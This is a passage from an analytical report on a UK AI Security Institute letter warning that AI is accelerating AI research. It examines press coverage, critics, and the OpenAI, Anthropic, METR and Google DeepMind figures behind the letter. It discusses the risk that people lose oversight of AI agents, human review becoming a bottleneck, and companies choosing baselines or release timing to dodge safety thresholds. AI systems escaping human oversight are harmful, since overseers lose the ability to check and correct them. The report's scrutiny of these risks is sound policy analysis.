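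He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The Prime Minister's Office pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defenses and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but did not say how much would go to testing.

The most concrete domestic measures concern cyber-attacks. The Department for Work and Pensions had suffered an attack the week before, apparently with the help of AI tools. Burnham ordered an investigation, a review of every department's defenses and an amendment to a cyber security bill. These measures would help if automated research produced better hacking tools sooner, but they would not show the government what was happening inside AI companies.

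The letter was only one cause of this response, and it gave Burnham an official written reason for a policy he was already developing. Byrne writes that many of Burnham's principles had appeared two weeks earlier in a parliamentary report on AI safety, and Burnham had promised the United Nations in September that he would work toward standards. He had also spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter.

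### The hedge in the press

News reports that quoted the letter at length generally included the phrase "highly uncertain", as Self, The Straits Times and Faisal did. Headlines left it out, though several kept the weaker hedge "could", as in PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026). That headline fairly summarises what the directors considered possible, but not how unsure they were.

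Other headlines changed the meaning. Woollacott's describes AI operating without human control "soon", although the directors gave no date. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) says the world has reached the tipping point, but Burnham said it was approaching one. Faisal's headline says AI "is outpacing" human oversight, but the article quotes the directors saying only that it could.

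The news site AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026) was the least accurate report of the letter. It reported a "finding" that recursive self-improvement had sped up sharply in recent months. The directors had written that the prospect of it had come closer, which could be true even if it had never happened. The mistake is easy to make because some people use the term more loosely, as OpenAI did in its June blueprint.

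### Too alarmist, or too mild?

In the first days, most coverage reported the letter's argument without disputing it. Fischer-Nielsen (2026), in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, told Danish readers that the letter was ominous and had raised eyebrows around the world. ai-monitor found its tone remarkably sober and saw no reason to panic, but concluded that the letter had shown that people's control over AI is an illusion. That goes beyond the directors' claim, which was that people risk losing control in the future.

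In September, two months before the letter, Lambert (2026) made the case in *Where I stand on RSI* that such warnings are alarmist. He argued that the culture of the leading AI companies and of San Francisco amplifies any concern about AI. He recalled that the main risks in the loud debates of 2023 and 2024 had not arrived when forecast, and he warned that exaggerating the timing or severity of risks is itself harmful. He wrote that the step from incidents like the Hugging Face attack to human extinction "feels very religious".

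Some of this criticism applies to the letter. Its evidence of acceleration comes largely from the companies whose culture Lambert distrusts, and their staff could overestimate how much AI helps them. But Lambert accepts that thousands of agents work fairly productively there, so he doesn't reject the letter's starting point. The directors also avoided the errors he criticizes most by giving no timeline that could prove wrong and by warning mainly about oversight and unspecified harm rather than extinction.

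People who want stronger action could call the letter and the prime minister's response too mild. ai-monitor called voluntary commitments by companies a blunt weapon and argued that rules tied to a model's release come too late. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent testing, but announced no legal duty to accept the testing.

Campaigners had already asked for more in September, when Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded for the Future of Life Institute to the call by 21 countries for mandatory testing. He wanted companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately. The Manchester Compact contains no such limit, and the UK had not signed even the September call. Khan's objection to OpenAI's blueprint, that there is no agreed measure of recursive self-improvement, would also apply to an immediate limit. A cap on something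 measurable, such as the computing power a company uses for experiments designed by AI systems, would be easier to enforce, but only if the company had to open its records.

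## The company and METR figures behind the letter

De Zoete and Burnikell relied on figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR for their claim that AI was already speeding up AI development. OpenAI measures how often its agents finish the tasks researchers give them, Anthropic estimates the share of its research that its model Claude leads, and METR estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. The figures were all less than three months old when the directors wrote the letter.

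### How often OpenAI's agents finish a task

OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) on 18 November, eleven days before the letter. It estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, presented the 25% as a poor result in core software engineering, a much broader category than the one OpenAI measured.

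The company had described its method in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). It grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. This probably overstates how often the agents succeed, because tasks with a clear outcome tend to be easier to get right as well as to judge. The classifier can also be wrong, as AI judges often were in the international network's joint exercise.

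Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the March and October rates describe different sets of tasks. If researchers learned over the summer which jobs agents do well, the rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved. If they grew bolder and handed over harder jobs of the same length, the rate understates how much the agents improved. OpenAI's September data show researchers delegating more high-level work, which suggests that they did grow bolder.

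The time an agent saves depends on how long it takes to brief the agent and check its work, as well as on its success rate. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of completing a task that takes a researcher three hours by hand. If briefing and checking take 20 minutes, and the researcher does the task by hand when the agent fails, the average time is just under two hours, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. If briefing and checking take an hour, the speed-up falls to about 1.15 times. At the 25% success rate for serving code, with the same hour of briefing and checking, using the agent would take longer on average than doing the task by hand.

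In the six months before the September post, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote. OpenAI expected the overall pace of research to lag behind these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

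The second company figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, with people supervising at a high level, up from about 1% some months earlier. Campbell (2026) reported the figure on 17 September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic also published measurements of how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power.

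This figure is a closer measure of the automation of AI research than a completion rate is, because it covers all of the company's research, not just the tasks that people hand over. But it depends on how the company counts work. If agents ran a thousand small experiments that no person would have bothered with, counting experiments would greatly increase Claude's share, though the research might have gained little. Weighting the work by its usefulness would avoid this, but somebody at the company would have to judge what was useful.

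The jump from 1% to 26% is striking however it is counted. Growth can't continue at that rate, because the share can less than quadruple before it reaches 100%. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and plausibly that research would be almost fully automated by the end of that year. His extrapolation is sound only if the remaining research is about as easy to hand over to Claude as the work it already does.

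A little evidence suggests that it might be. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison of Claude with human researchers at making AI research decisions, usually a weak point for models. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time. However, this comparison also came from Anthropic's staff.

### METR's estimate and its error range

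METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

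METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before.

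The table converts each of METR's figures into the time Anthropic would now need for what used to be a year's progress.

| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier period | Time for a year's former progress |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times | 6.3 months |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 8 to 4.3 months |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 10.9 to 4.1 months |
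| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 8.6 months |

The choice of method affects the estimate more than sampling error does. An estimate of 1.1 would mean Anthropic's pace of progress has hardly changed, while 2.9 would mean it now makes nearly three years of its former progress in one. METR gave two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

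METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Other factors probably contributed more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stressed that METR had cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause.

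Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so there may be stronger evidence than what was published. METR could still share its broad conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have resolved the question.

### Why the figures can't be added or swapped

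OpenAI's completion rate doubled between March and October, and Anthropic's pace of improvement roughly doubled over the past year. These two doublings are unrelated. An agent can go from finishing a quarter of its tasks to finishing half without doubling the speed of research, especially if researchers delegate few tasks. If they delegated only a tenth of their two-to-four-hour tasks, a 46% success rate would mean that agents finished less than 5% of all such tasks. The 46% and 26% figures also can't be added together, because the first is a share of the tasks that OpenAI's agents received and the second is a share of all the research at another company.

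The 26% alone can't account for METR's doubling either. The bottleneck formula limits the speedup to 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35 times, for a company that makes 26% of its work instant and leaves the rest unchanged. To double its pace, it would also have to do the other 74% about 1.5 times as fast. That is quite possible, because AI also writes code and runs experiments in projects that people lead.

But even this comparison is too generous, because METR estimated the pace at which models improve, not the pace at which researchers work. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training, and researchers only supply the algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what this implies. Call the old rate of growth from algorithms *s* and from training compute *c*. If total growth doubles while *c* stays the same,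 the new rate from algorithms, *s′*, must satisfy

$$s'+c=2(s+c),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{s'}{s}=2+\frac{c}{s}$$

Algorithms must now improve 2.5 times as fast as before if they used to contribute twice as much as computing power, or three times as fast if the two contributed equally. Cotra arrived at the same range, then widened it to between two and three because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

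She then accounted for the computing power researchers need to test ideas. In a simple model that gives labor and experiments equal weight, the pace of discovery grows only with the square root of labor, so tripling the pace without more computing power would take nine times the labor. Her range of two to three therefore became four to nine, which she raised to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

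Cotra noted that Anthropic staff informally report a similar gain of about twelvefold. Such reports deserve little weight. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report was too small and too coarse to show much about the level of risk. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says that an earlier estimate by Anthropic's researchers of their own gain, roughly fourfold, is likely too high.

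A tenfold gain is also hard to reconcile with Claude's 26% share. Even if Claude did its part instantly, people would have to do the remaining 74% more than seven times as fast as before. AI may speed up human-led work that much, or Claude's share may have grown much larger by October. The simple model may also overstate how much extra labor a doubling requires, or the true acceleration may be closer to 1.4 than 2. The published data aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

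### Google DeepMind's two answers

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

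Then, in an interview published on the date of AISI's letter, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Things may have changed in a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely to mean any help AI gives in building its successor. AI could also have been a major factor without speeding up progress, if it made up for ideas getting harder to find. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements, though they were the company's own.

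Google's October result is compatible with METR's, because one company can accelerate while another doesn't. METR's lower figure for all developers' models is what one would expect if that had happened. But Google's result is evidence against applying METR's estimate to the whole industry. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) correctly reported the doubling only for Anthropic.

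### When the tested company supplies the evidence

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with what METR had learned from the private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought a higher figure was plausible, but that the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Nothing in the public version was false, but "roughly two" would have given readers a much better idea of the speedup.

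The number mattered because Anthropic's own warning threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as expected without significant AI contributions and it is plausible that automation is substantially responsible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the study, Anthropic wrote in its November share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though by her reading it already had.

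Whether AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic depends partly on the baseline. Suppose progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed. Without AI, the pace would then be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI has raised it by a factor of about 1.7. The pace has therefore doubled relative to the earlier years, but not quite relative to what Anthropic could manage today without AI. A company that picks the baseline after seeing the data can choose whether it has met its own threshold.

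Companies have reason to overstate their progress to impress investors, but also to understate it, because crossing a threshold can bring extra obligations. Google DeepMind, for example, ties a higher level of security to a substantial acceleration from AI. Companies could also change the result by timing their releases. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes comparing each company's newest frontier model with the one before it, but a ten-point gain made in five months would look half as fast if the company waited ten months to release the model.

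Such a delay would affect AISI, which may wait months for the strongest models, more than it would affect a tester working inside the company. Even with perfect tests, AISI could notice an acceleration late. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks the released models alone could still be read as showing a one-time jump with Mythos, not a lasting change in pace.

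AISI still has reason to use company data, because some facts are available nowhere else. In August, OpenAI restricted where its Astra model could run. The computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work it analyzed then fell by 59% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Anyone designing a limit on AI research would want to know about this shift, which tests of a finished model would not have revealed.

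AISI could rely on such data more safely if it agreed the definitions with companies before seeing the results, asked for the underlying records and compared the same measures every few months. METR's terms with Anthropic are a useful precedent because they let METR state what it could not show. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These arrangements still depend on the companies' consent, as the American access agreements do. OpenAI has said the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. In correspondence that the UK Parliament published after the Hugging Face attack, a parliamentarian asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

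### How well the figures support the letter

The directors' claim that AI is speeding up AI development is well supported for Anthropic. Every version of METR's calculation gave a result above one, although the lowest showed little acceleration, and METR had seen internal data that AISI's tests can't provide. The figures cited for OpenAI establish only that agents are doing more research tasks, which is a weaker claim. Google DeepMind's October report leaves it uncertain whether the directors' claim holds for the industry as a whole.

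The figures also fit the directors' statement that recursive self-improvement has come closer. Agents went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it, and agents at OpenAI succeed more often than before. The directors' phrase "highly uncertain" fairly describes how fast progress would be after full automation. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation will arrive sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. He thinks the doubling rules out limited computing power stopping an acceleration at the outset, but that some better algorithms may emerge only when companies train larger models.

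Company data may support the letter best on oversight, which gets less attention than the speed-up. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the company's bottleneck. Anthropic can keep those reviews and accept a slower pace, or cut them back and go faster with less control. If it keeps publishing its new oversight measurements, they should show which it is doing.
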